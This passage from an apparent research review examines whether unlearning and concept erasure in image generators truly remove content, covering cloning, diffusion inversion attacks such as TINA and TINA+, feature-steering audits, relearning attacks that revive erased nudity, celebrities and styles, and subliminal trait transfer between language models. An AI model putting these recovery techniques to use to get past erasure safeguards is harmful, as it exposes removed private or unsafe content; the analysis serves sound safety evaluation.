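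Clones can also be used to build other models. Hu and Pang cloned a generator of bedroom pictures, then trained the clone further on photographs of classrooms. It drew classrooms better than a model trained on them from scratch, with an FID of 16.47 instead of 20.34. A developer who wanted to honour a deletion request everywhere would have to find the models built from the clone as well as the clone itself.

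It is less clear how much memorisation survives the copying. Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, studied distillation that turns a slow diffusion model into one that needs only one or a few steps. They deliberately used teachers that had memorised a lot. For a teacher trained on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 21.7% of the generated images had an SSCD similarity above 0.6 to a training image, compared with 2.8% for its student. With 5,000 ImageNet training images, the share fell from 17.4% for the teacher to 2.7% for the student, with little change in FID.

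The effect was much weaker on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the average SSCD similarity to the training images fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 in one setting. Memorisation tended to rise as distillation went on, though it stayed well below the teacher's level.

Jiang and Zou explain the reduction with a simplified mathematical model in which distillation mostly strengthens features that many images share. However, their student models started from the teacher's weights, and consistency distillation normally trains on noisy versions of real images, as Koutlis and colleagues point out. Some of the students' remaining copies of training images may therefore have come from those weights or real images rather than from the teacher's outputs.

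### What the outputs carry

The opposing view is that a clone trained only on outputs cannot contain anything that the outputs do not carry. This follows from a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the removed image, $Y$ all the pictures the attacker collects and $C$ the finished clone. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the pictures reveal about the image. The information that $Y$ and $C$ together give about $X$ can be split in two ways:

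$$I(X;Y)+I(X;C\mid Y)=I(X;C)+I(X;Y\mid C)$$

Suppose the attacker made the clone from the collected pictures and random choices alone. Someone who already has the pictures then learns nothing more about $X$ from the clone, so $I(X;C\mid Y)=0$. The last term can't be negative, which leaves

$$I(X;C)\le I(X;Y)$$

If the unlearned generator's pictures had exactly the same distribution as those of the retrained reference, nobody could tell a clone of one from a clone of the other, no matter how much information about the unlearned images remained in the original weights. A clone would not inherit an image that DoRI can recover from those weights but that never influences an ordinary picture.

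The weak point of this argument is the word "carry", because outputs can contain information that nobody notices. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small "teacher" language models to favour a particular animal, had them write number sequences, and trained "student" models on those sequences. When student and teacher came from the same base model, 97% of the students became more likely to name the animal than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When student and teacher had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

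This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the numbers did contain information about the preference. In the same-model tests, how often each number appeared was enough to preserve 40% to 92% of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the result to images. When a language model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats served as an image generator's text encoder, the generator produced images of cats more often.

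An unlearned model's outputs can also leak information about the forgotten data. *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (2025) describes an attack that uses an unlearned classifier to label images, then trains a student model on those labels to identify which class the forgotten images belonged to.

*BitMark* (2025) presents an invisible watermark that developers can add to generated pictures and that passes to models trained on them. In a second model of the same design, a detector found the mark 99.7% of the time while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked pictures. Such a mark could help a developer find clones and forward a deletion request to their owners, but it would not remove anything.

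*Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that the leading watermarks for latent diffusion models do not survive copying. *HMARK* (2025) presents one designed to do so.

None of this makes it likely that a whole photograph would pass unseen into a clone. Specifying one favourite out of ten animals takes three to four bits of information, and a watermark can repeat its pattern in every picture. A recognisable photograph takes thousands of bits, and if unlearning succeeds, there is little reason to expect the generator's other pictures to contain them.

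### Rare leaks among many pictures

In practice, an unlearned generator might still produce the removed image once in a while. If it does so with probability $p$ in each picture, an attacker who collects $n$ pictures can expect $np$ copies, and the chance of getting at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the 50,000 queries used against GANs, this gives:

| How often the generator produces the image | Expected copies | Chance of at least one |
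|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 pictures | 50 | almost 100% |
| Once in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Once in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

If the generator reproduces an unlearned image once in a million pictures, an attacker would need about three million pictures for a 95% chance of collecting a copy of it. A developer who checks a few hundred pictures after unlearning could easily miss a leak of one in 1,000, but a cloner who collects 50,000 pictures would get about 50 copies.

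A clone may not reproduce a leaked image even if the attacker collected a copy of it for training, because generators tend to memorise pictures that recur many times in their training data. A picture that appears 50 times among 50,000 is a good candidate for memorisation, but one that appears once probably isn't. In either case, the attacker already has the leaked image among the collected pictures and doesn't need a clone to reconstruct it. A clone that does reproduce the image makes the leak worse by exposing it to people who have only the clone.

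For text-to-image models, the leak rate depends heavily on the prompts, because memorised images appear mainly in response to their own captions. A cloner might trigger many of these images by copying captions from a public image dataset, but might never trigger one with ordinary prompts. After unlearning, the original captions may no longer work, and a cloner who can only type prompts can't enter the embeddings that DoRI finds.

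An attacker can use a GAN's discriminator to make rare leaks more common if the developer unlearned only the generator. Suppose the removed photograph was one of 200,000 training images, and the unlearned generator still produces it once in a million pictures. The photograph is then five times as common in the training data as in the output. An attacker who filtered the output with an ideal discriminator that still reflected the old training data would keep the photograph five times as often as the average picture. Filtering would raise the chance of a copy among 50,000 kept pictures from 5% to 22%.

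Filtering can't recover an image that the generator never produces. But an attacker could in principle train a new generator against the old discriminator, as in ordinary GAN training, without relying on the unlearned generator's pictures. Sun and colleagues' GAN unlearning method reduces this risk because it also changes the discriminator.

### Fresh students and students with the old weights

The data-processing argument also fails when the student starts from the old weights, because information can then reach the student without passing through the outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters in language models.

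They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. The oracle is the retrained reference. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to give the same next-word probabilities as the oracle on both languages. Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly.

The difference appeared when Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean text for 500 steps. The student with the old weights quickly relearned Korean, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had no earlier training on Korean. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore produce nearly identical outputs while only one still holds the forgotten skill in its weights.

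Developers don't normally have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had gone through three standard unlearning methods. Fresh students again relearned much more slowly than their unlearned teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The weakest result came from a teacher that had unlearned arithmetic badly, still solving 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones. The best teacher solved 1.3% and 80%.

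A fresh student costs a great deal to train. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ instead of discarding them and then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. A larger $\alpha$ made the forgotten skill slower to return but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. On a larger model, it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues think this happened because they trained that model too briefly after damaging it.

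The experiment supports the view that content hidden in the weights does not pass through the outputs. The test was fairly demanding in one respect, because the students saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which reveal much more than finished text would. But Korean is a broad skill, unlike a single photograph. Lee and colleagues also measured how fast a skill returns with training and didn't look for particular training texts in the students.

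Nobody appears to have published an experiment that clones an unlearned image generator from its pictures and then looks for the removed images in the clone. The closest experiment is in *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026), which studied how well concept erasure survives when developers speed up a model. Ziv and Sharif erased nudity from FLUX Dev, a text-to-image model that normally takes 50 steps, and distilled the erased model into a four-step student. The student produced nudity more often than the erased teacher.

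The student may not have inherited the concept that its teacher no longer showed, because Ziv and Sharif found that distillation had a similar effect without any erasure: a nudity detector flagged 26% of the original FLUX Dev's pictures and 33% of its student's. They also found that taking fewer steps generally made unsafe pictures more common. The student started from the teacher's weights, so even a real return of the concept would not show that the student learned it from the teacher's outputs. Nudity is a concept that many pictures share, so the result is weak evidence about a single memorised photograph.

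Researchers could test this more directly by cloning the version of Stable Diffusion pruned with Chavhan and colleagues' method. DoRI recovered most of the memorised images from that pruned model, but if the data-processing argument holds in practice, it should recover almost none from a fresh clone.

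## Whether a recovered image comes from the model or from the attacker

Running DoRI on a fresh clone would be informative only if DoRI doesn't supply the image itself. An attack that starts from the removed picture adjusts some input, such as a text embedding or the starting noise, until the model's output matches the picture. If the input has enough adjustable numbers, the attacker may end up writing the picture into it, and the model then does little more than decode the input. In that case, a match wouldn't show that the model had stored the picture.

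This worry is greatest for attacks on the starting noise. In Stable Diffusion the noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it could hold the whole picture. These attacks also have some of the highest success rates against erased models, and much of the evidence that erased concepts stay in the weights depends on whether the recovered images come from the model or from the attacker.

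### Running the sampler backwards

The usual sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so nobody can retrace its path. A variant called DDIM leaves out the fresh noise. For a given model and prompt, each starting noise then leads to exactly one picture, and diffusion inversion tries to work back from a picture to the noise that would produce it. People also use inversion to edit real photographs by finding the noise for a photograph, changing the prompt and generating again.

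Let $z_t$ be the compressed picture at step $t$, so that $z_0$ is the finished picture and $z_T$ the starting noise, and let $c$ be the prompt. At each step, the network predicts the noise $e_t=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. DDIM estimates the finished picture by removing all of this noise, then puts back the amount of it that suits the next step:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(z_t-e_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big),\qquad z_{t-1}=e_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}+\hat z_0\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

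Inversion solves this for the noisier picture:

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on how much noise belongs at each step. $z_t$ appears on both sides because the network takes the noisier picture as input to predict its noise. Standard inversion instead uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$, since neighbouring steps are nearly alike. The tester starts with the compressed picture and applies the formula about 50 times to get a starting noise. Running the sampler forwards from that noise should then reproduce the picture. Small errors build up over the steps, so better methods repeat each step until the estimate settles.

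### Is the noise a likely one?

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, a paper for the 2025 CVPR conference on computer vision, inverted pictures of erased concepts on models that had gone through nine erasure methods. They accepted that finding *some* noise for a picture proves little. If a model has forgotten churches, they argued, no noise that the sampler might plausibly draw should produce a good picture of one. So they measured how likely each recovered noise was:

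$$-\log p(z_T)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2}\|z_T\|^2,\qquad k=16{,}384$$

Random noise scores about 23,250. The formula looks only at the overall size of the noise, so a list of zeros counts as the likeliest of all, although the model draws badly from it. For this reason Rusanovsky and colleagues used a relative measure. They inverted pictures of the erased concept and ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard collection, and compared how far each group's scores lay from those of random noise:

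$$d=\frac{\text{distance of erased-concept pictures from random noise}}{\text{distance of ordinary photographs from random noise}}$$

A value near 1 means the erased concept is about as plausible as anything else, and a large value would indicate real forgetting. The table gives results for Erased Stable Diffusion and the original model. Pixel accuracy is in decibels, and higher is better.

| Concept | Pixel accuracy, erased | Pixel accuracy, original | $d$, erased | $d$, original |
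|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.76 | 28.71 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.47 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93 | 28.97 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.27 | 27.61 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased models still retain the erased concepts. The similarity between the erased and original models fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if the test didn't measure what a model retains. For the tench, all seven erased models and the original reached the same accuracy to two decimal places. That suggests the limit came from the step that compresses and decompresses the picture, which all eight share, rather than from anything they had learned about fish. Testing a model that had never learned the concept would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

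They also tested inversion on a picture that no model should have learned. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, inverted the result and put the regenerated patches back in order. Reconstruction accuracy was about 15 decibels, compared with 26 for the intact church, and the noise that inversion found was less likely. So inversion can't make the network reproduce every picture equally well. But a scrambled church is unlike any natural picture, so a model that had seen millions of photographs, none of them of a church, would presumably also do better on the intact one.

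Rusanovsky and colleagues also found that many different starting noises yield nearly the same picture. For each of five pictures per concept, they made at least ten attempts, each beginning with an unrelated photograph. They adjusted the photograph's compressed version until it decompressed into the target picture, then inverted the adjusted version to get a starting noise. The resulting noises were far apart, with average cosine distances of about 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Pixel accuracy for churches fell to about 23 decibels, though a classifier still recognised most of them.

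They suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable, since a developer would have to deal with all these noises. That may be too pessimistic, because the variety comes from the attacker adjusting the compressed picture, a step that uses only the decompression network, which concept erasure leaves unchanged. The original model also gave about the same results as the erased ones. The experiment is good evidence that blocking one starting noise would achieve little, but it doesn't show that the model keeps many memories of the picture.

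### A network that knows nothing

TINA, an attack published at CVPR 2026, inverts pictures with an empty prompt. Inverting with the concept's name works badly on an erased model because the erasure counteracts the name. An empty prompt avoids this but makes the errors of standard inversion worse. TINA therefore adjusts $z_t$ at each step until it satisfies the exact equation, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fp}}(z_t)=\big\|a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\big\|^2$$

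where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The erased model then generates a picture from the resulting noise, also with an empty prompt, and a classifier checks whether the concept is back.

In August 2026 the developers of TINA published a correction. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, ran the attack on a network of the same design as Stable Diffusion's but with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so anything it "recovers" must come from the attacker. With 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and 50 in Van Gogh's style, the classifier found the target at these rates:

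| Attack on the random network | Taylor Swift | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 86% | 48% |
| TINA | 88% | 60% |
| TINA, starting from a slightly noisy picture | 60% | 28% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

This can happen, in the extreme case, with a network that always predicts zero noise. The inversion formula then scales the picture's values down slightly at each step, and the sampler scales them back up by the same factors. The apparent starting noise is therefore a faint copy of Taylor Swift's picture. The random network is not quite this simple, but Xiang and colleagues found that $z_t$ also shrank during inversion on that network, when its size should have grown towards that of random noise.

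TINA+ penalises this shrinking. If someone adds the proper amount of random noise to $z_0$, the squared size, which Xiang and colleagues call energy, should on average be

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

with $D=16{,}384$ for Stable Diffusion. The energy varies around this average with variance

$$v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2$$

TINA+ calculates how many standard deviations the actual energy lies from the average, and adds a penalty to the loss when it is more than ten below:

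$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{eng}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

At the last step almost no signal is left, so the expected energy is about 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 181. The penalty applies below roughly 14,600. A faint copy of a photograph would have an energy near zero, about 90 standard deviations below the expected value. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion, where the check is unreliable, by adding random noise to the picture. This step, listed in the table as "slightly noisy picture", reduced the false recoveries but did not eliminate them.

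On erased models, TINA+ still succeeded most of the time. After erasure with STEREO, which trains against prompts that revive a concept, all five text-based attacks had a 0% success rate on three celebrities. TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Elon Musk in 46% and Adam Lambert in 64%. Across eight erasure methods, its average success rates for four kinds of object ranged from 75% to 90%. After STEREO, it recovered the tench 66% of the time, compared with 2% for the learned-word attack of Pham and colleagues.

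### The missing control

Xiang and colleagues exposed a real flaw in TINA with a random network. But a network that can't remove noise from any picture is a weak comparison. The harder question is whether a capable model, trained on millions of faces but never on Taylor Swift's, would pass the same test. It might well, since inversion is useful for photo editing precisely because it works on private snapshots that were never in the training data.

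The energy penalty doesn't show whether a recovered image comes from the model or from the attacker. Xiang and colleagues report that the penalty stays inactive on the original Stable Diffusion, because a trained network already keeps the energy near its proper level. A model trained without images of Taylor Swift would probably do the same, so the penalty would remove false recoveries from the random network but not from a trained one. The penalty also depends only on the total energy, which can be the same for a list of random numbers and a list that contains the outline of a face.

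Xiang and colleagues found that the noises recovered for churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench looked alike, but when an erased model processed them, its internal activations fell into a separate group for each. This suggests that the erased model still distinguishes these things. It doesn't show that the model learned them as concepts, since a network trained without images of churches or fish would probably also respond differently to pictures of the two.

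The celebrity results suggest that the weights matter. After the weaker Erased Stable Diffusion, TINA+ succeeded with all three celebrities between 94% and 98% of the time. STEREO cut the rate for Musk from 98% to 46%. The pictures and the classifier did not cause that drop, since they had worked on the weaker edit. If the attacker had supplied everything and the model had only passed it on, STEREO should have made little difference. But Lu and colleagues found that STEREO also damages a model's ability to draw unrelated things, and this general damage could explain the drop too.

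Xiang and colleagues generated these pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping 50 of each celebrity, so none of them was a training image. A success therefore means that the erased model reproduced a picture from the original model closely enough for a classifier to recognize the person. It doesn't show that the model stored any photograph of Taylor Swift. The attacker also had to have the picture before the attack began.

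A simple check would be to invert photographs of people who can't have been in the training data, and to identify the results with a classifier trained to recognize their faces. If TINA+ regenerated these people as readily as Taylor Swift, the 94% would be weak evidence of memory. Pham and colleagues ran a test closer to this on their own attack by leaving one digit out of a small model's training data.

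### How many steps the search needs

The DoRI experiments have a better control because they also tried unmemorised images on the same capable network, and a 50-step search failed to reproduce them. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the search needs more than 500 steps to make the model produce an arbitrary image. An attacker can therefore encode an image in the text embedding with enough steps, but a memorised image takes far fewer.

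This gives testers a reason to limit the number of search steps. If a search with thousands of steps recovered a photograph from an unlearned model, it would not show that the model had retained the photograph, since the same search could probably recover one the model was never trained on. The 50-step results after light pruning are much harder to explain that way. The number of steps can't be used to judge inversion, which starts with the whole picture and takes the same number of steps whether or not the model was trained on it.

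The step count is still an indirect measure. It depends on how far the embedding moves at each step and perhaps on the picture. A plain product photograph might be easier to write into an embedding than a crowded street, regardless of what the model has memorised, so a fair comparison would use unmemorised pictures of similar complexity. Unlearning could also slow the search without removing the image, by making the gradients less useful. Failure within 50 steps is therefore weaker evidence that the image is gone than success is that it remains.

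The comparison also works much better for a photograph than for a concept. Hardly any model produces a particular photograph by chance, but a model that has learned about buildings, towers and stained glass may produce a passable image of a church with a little help.

### Erased concepts under ordinary noise

The simplest way to ensure that a recovered image doesn't come from the attacker's picture is to test the model without one. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues prompted models for the erased concept in the usual way and changed only the random starting noise. They did not search for a noise that would get around the erasure. Developers often test a prompt with one fixed noise, so they can miss a concept that returns under another.

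For objects, the effect was small. Komaei Koma and colleagues generated 500 pictures of each of ten erased objects and counted how often a classifier's first guess was the erased object. The averages for five erasure methods ranged from 0% to 2.6%, compared with 78.2% for the original model. UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula, had the worst results and still produced garbage trucks in 14.8% of pictures and churches in 8.4%. For artistic styles, Erased Stable Diffusion failed on about 16% of pictures in the crayon style, whereas two newer methods, ACE and RECELER, failed on none of the ten styles tested.

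In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues got much higher rates with different prompts. Before trying to revive anything, they checked whether six erasure methods had worked. They used 20 prompts for each concept, set in scenes such as a street or a close-up portrait, and ten starting noises for each prompt. They counted only cases where the original model had clearly drawn the concept. Across cats, bicycles, trucks and fire hydrants, the erased models still drew the object in about a fifth of these cases. The lowest and highest rates were both for bicycles, at 1% after one method and 85% after another. A more lenient cut-off and the choice of methods probably each explain part of the difference from the September results.

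Nobody can attribute these trucks and churches to a picture that the attacker supplied. They show that the model can still draw the concept, and that a customer using a web page could get it to do so. But they are plain failures of erasure, so they reveal little about content that an effective erasure has hidden. In the September test, no tench or French horns appeared after UCE, yet the learned words of Lu and colleagues usually brought back concepts that UCE had erased. Even zero returns in 500 pictures would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. As far as anyone has checked, a garbage truck that appears under ordinary noise is a new picture, not a copy of a training photograph.

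### Restoring a concept from inside the network

Shi and colleagues set aside the cases where the concept still appeared, then tried to bring it back in the others by intervening inside the model. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that represents the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They trained it only on the original model. Then they ran pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", through the original and erased models, and looked for features that responded to "cat" in the original model but much less in the erased one.

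They picked ten such features in each of three layers. While the erased model generated a picture, they added the missing response to its activity $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ contains the average difference between "cat" and "dog" in the original model for the ten chosen features and zeros for all others. $W_d$ translates features back into the layer's activity, $\sigma$ puts them on the right scale, and $\alpha$ is a strength the tester sets beforehand. The tester uses the same numbers at every position in the picture, at every step and for every prompt.

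The tests excluded the scenes used to choose the features. They compared two versions, which chose the layers differently. The more successful version brought back the erased object in 68% of cases on average, while random features and features for a different concept each did so in 4%. For artistic styles the average was 24%, nearly all of it from one painter, Seurat. The less successful version reached 48% for objects and 2% for styles.

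Detection results can overstate how well the method works. Some pictures had cat fur but no cat, and some of the recovered bicycles were repeated frames that displaced the person in the prompt. Shi and colleagues also call the main experiment exploratory, because they had looked at some of the test results while settling the procedure. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new pictures of cats after UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none of 48 for random features. The main experiment had given 68% and 76% for cats after UCE. In a sample rated by three people, 10 of the 20 pictures with the added features contained a recognisable cat in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 with random features.

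Here too the attacker supplies something, because the added numbers come from the original model and can make a cat appear even when the prompt doesn't mention one. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the erased model retained. But the numbers contain far less information than a picture. The same numbers are added at every position, so they can't specify where the ears go or which way the cat is facing, and the rest of the network must determine that. This makes it more plausible than with inversion that much of the ability to draw cats survived, although part of it might be an ability to draw dogs and other animals, which the model never lost.

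The choice of features supports the same conclusion. In the less successful version of the test, restoring features that the erasure had weakened revived objects in 48% of cases, while boosting features that it had left alone revived them in only 8%. This would make sense if erasure mostly interrupts a signal that later parts of the network can still use.

Failure to recover a style is harder to interpret, because the style may still be in the model. The selected features hardly ever revived the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but the brushwork of all three painters returned when Shi and colleagues added the whole average difference between the two kinds of prompt instead of reducing it to a few features.

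## Whether forgetting lasts when the weights change again

SAE-Audit does not change the erased model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can train them further, and removed content often returns when they do, which is called relearning. People who think unlearned content remains hidden in the model take a quick return as a sign that it was never removed. Others reply that a capable model learns almost anything quickly, and point out that hobbyists teach Stable Diffusion a new face from a handful of photographs.

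If removed images return after further training, that is stronger evidence that unlearning left them in the weights when the training used only other images, because the model had little to learn the removed content from. A model trained on the removed images may have learned them again. Removed images can also return without an attacker, when a developer carries out later deletion requests.

### Training on the removed concept

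MemoRa, the attack that Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tried on nine erasure methods, needs only a few pictures of the removed concept. It applies diffusion inversion to each picture on the unlearned model, then blends pairs of the resulting noisy versions to make more training pictures. Finally it trains a LoRA adapter, which takes about 15 minutes. Polowczyk and colleagues scored the result by how much of the lost ability came back:

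$$\text{recovery}=\frac{P_{\text{MemoRa}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$P$ is the share of pictures in which a classifier detects the concept. The table shows recovery for six of the methods. EraseDiff trains the model to predict meaningless noise for the forget set, AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, and Scissorhands retrains the weights most sensitive to the concept.

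| Method | Nudity | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 42% | 92% | 75% | 48% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 60% | 81% | 72% | 49% |
| SalUn | 8% | 85% | 62% | 51% |
| EraseDiff | 7% | 52% | 51% | 17% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| Scissorhands | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

When a concept is easy to recover, Polowczyk and colleagues call the forgetting short-term and suggest that the concept was only hidden. When it resists recovery, they call the forgetting long-term and suggest that something else has replaced the concept. SalUn's results show that whether forgetting lasts depends on the concept as well as the method.

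The low scores may have other causes. In the nudity test, Scissorhands raised FID from 17 to 129, so its model had become worse at generating images in general. AdvUnlearn kept FID at 19, but it changes the text encoder, while MemoRa's adapter goes into the network that removes noise. That network may still be able to draw a parachute but no longer get a usable encoding of the word "parachute" from the text encoder.

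High scores are ambiguous too, because LoRA is a standard way to teach a model something new. Polowczyk and colleagues tried to rule out new learning by training on nude pictures of one sex and testing on the other. After they trained the model from Erased Stable Diffusion on men only, a detector's count of exposed breasts in 100 pictures of women rose from 39 to 158, the same as for the original model. The pictures of men couldn't have taught this directly. Still, the model had already learned a good deal about women's bodies from pictures that the erasure had not targeted, and the researchers did not compare it with a model that had never been trained on nudity.

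### Comparing with a model that never knew

*UNO* includes such a comparison, though for variational autoencoders, generators that learn to compress pictures into a short list of numbers and rebuild them. The experiment removed the digit 1 from a model of handwritten digits (MNIST) and male faces from a model of celebrity faces (CelebA). Each unlearned model then trained on 20 of the removed images for 50 steps, and so did a retrained reference. The score compares how much of the class each regained:

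$$\Delta=\frac{\big|p^{(50)}-p^{(0)}\big|}{\big|p^{(50)}_{\text{ref}}-p^{(0)}_{\text{ref}}\big|}$$

Here $p^{(t)}$ is the share of pictures generated after $t$ steps that show the removed class. A score above 1 means the unlearned model regained more than the reference did.

On CelebA, all four unlearning methods tested scored between 1.33 and 1.53, so the models regained male faces more readily than a reference model that had never trained on them. This supports the "hidden" view. On MNIST, five of the six methods scored between 0.26 and 0.32, and the sixth scored 0. These models regained less than the reference, so there is no sign of a hidden digit.

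A score below 1 doesn't prove that the digit is gone. The method that scored 0 was plain gradient ascent, which had wrecked the generator and raised its FID from 21 to 612. The other methods mostly kept good picture quality, but they may have made the digit 1 harder to learn than it would be for a model retrained without it. Each score comes from a single run with 128 generated pictures, and the tests removed whole classes rather than individual photographs.

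The speed of relearning means little without the reference model. Suppose that after 50 steps, 20% of an unlearned model's pictures show male faces. If the reference model reaches only 5%, the unlearned model probably retained something about male faces. If the reference model also reaches 20%, the result isn't evidence that the unlearned model retained anything. Lee and colleagues' finding that fresh students relearn slowly was informative because they also had a reference model. MemoRa's recovery scores have no such comparison, since nobody has retrained Stable Diffusion without pictures of parachutes.

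### Training on other images

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unstable Unlearning* that developers often combine unlearning with fine-tuning on other images when they update a model. They call the return of an unlearned concept during this process "concept resurgence".

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had a concept erased and fine-tuned them on ten other concepts in turn, with 50 pictures and eight passes through the data for each. For a model that had "golf ball" erased, the sequence ran from golf clubs and golf tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated the training pictures with a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, instructing it to leave out golf balls, and used a classifier to remove any pictures that still contained them.

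The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept before and after all ten rounds. The original model scored 98% on both concepts.

| Method | Golf ball, before | Golf ball, after | Van Gogh's style, before | Van Gogh's style, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0% | 54% | 8% | 44% |
| SalUn | 0% | 46% | 15% | 70% |
| UCE | 1% | 11% | 31% | 53% |
| RECELER | 0% | 4% | 0% | 13% |

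The results in *The Illusion of Unlearning* are more mixed than its abstract, which states that unlearned concepts will revive after fine-tuning, even on unrelated prompts. After fine-tuning, RECELER still suppressed both golf balls and Van Gogh's style well, and UCE still suppressed golf balls. UCE had never fully removed Van Gogh's style, even before fine-tuning.

The definition of revival in *The Illusion of Unlearning* also leaves out some failures. A concept counts as revived only if the classifier finds it in at least 30% of pictures and the pictures match their prompts nearly as well as the original model's do. The share of RECELER's pictures in which the classifier found nudity rose from 0% to 61% after fine-tuning, but this did not count as a revival because the pictures still matched their prompts poorly.

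The training pictures contained few if any golf balls, so a model never previously trained on golf balls could hardly have learned to draw them from these pictures. This makes the experiment better evidence of retention than MemoRa. However, the text encoder still handles the words "golf ball", and a model that can draw tennis balls and golf courses might combine them into something the classifier accepts, even without having retained golf balls.

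*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), largely closes this gap. Their small CIFAR-10 model takes a class label instead of text, so the label "automobile" means only what the model learned from its training pictures. They removed one class at a time and then ran their attack, DiMRA, which continues ordinary training on the other nine classes. The attacker doesn't need to know which class is missing.

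None of the unlearned models drew the missing class before the attack. After SalUn's longer unlearning run, 60,000 steps of DiMRA on the retained training images brought airplanes back in up to 19% of pictures and cats in up to 81%. With separate test images, which an attacker is more likely to have, the peaks were 4% and 69%. A model can't learn what the label "cat" means from nine classes without cats, although a classifier might mistake some dogs for cats. Much of the ability to draw cats must therefore have survived in the weights.

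Yuan and colleagues also removed Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures in 50 styles. For three of the erasure methods, 400 steps of DiMRA reversed the removal. The attack's training pictures came from the original model. An attacker wouldn't normally have that model, and one who did wouldn't need the attack. Yuan and colleagues assume that pictures from the unlearned model would have worked as well.

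They explain the reversal by what the unlearning methods minimise. Original training leaves the weights at a point where the loss on ordinary pictures is low. One part of the unlearning loss pulls the weights away from that point to make the model forget, while another keeps them close to it to protect other pictures. The forgetting part has no natural end point, for example when it trains a model to do badly on cats. When an attacker resumes ordinary training, only the pull towards the old weights remains.

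*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, which mainly examines image classifiers, explains that many unlearning methods appear to work because the network's internal features no longer line up with its last layer, and that simple fine-tuning can bring an erased concept back.

All of this evidence concerns classes, objects and styles. The closest result for individual photographs comes from Leghettas and Püschel, who found that further training after BEND restored up to eight of 48 memorised images.

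### Two defences against further training

Yuan and colleagues' defence, DiMUM, gives the forgetting part of the loss an end point. It pairs each removed prompt $c$ with a picture $x_0$ from the images to be kept, then trains the model on these pairs in the ordinary way:

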